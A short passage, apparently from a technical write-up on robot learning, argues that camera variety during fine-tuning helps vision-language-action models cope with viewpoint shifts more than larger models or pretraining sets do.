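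Of the four kinds of scale, only camera variety has controlled evidence that it reduces the performance lost to a viewpoint shift. Nearly all of that evidence comes from varying the cameras in the final stage of training, on the target tasks and robot. For someone fine-tuning a VLA, re-rendering or re-filming the demonstrations from more camera positions is much more likely to help than switching to a model with more parameters or a larger pretraining set. Pretraining on many cameras might also help, particularly if fine-tuning preserves what the model learned, but the published scores of large pretrained models don't yet demonstrate this.
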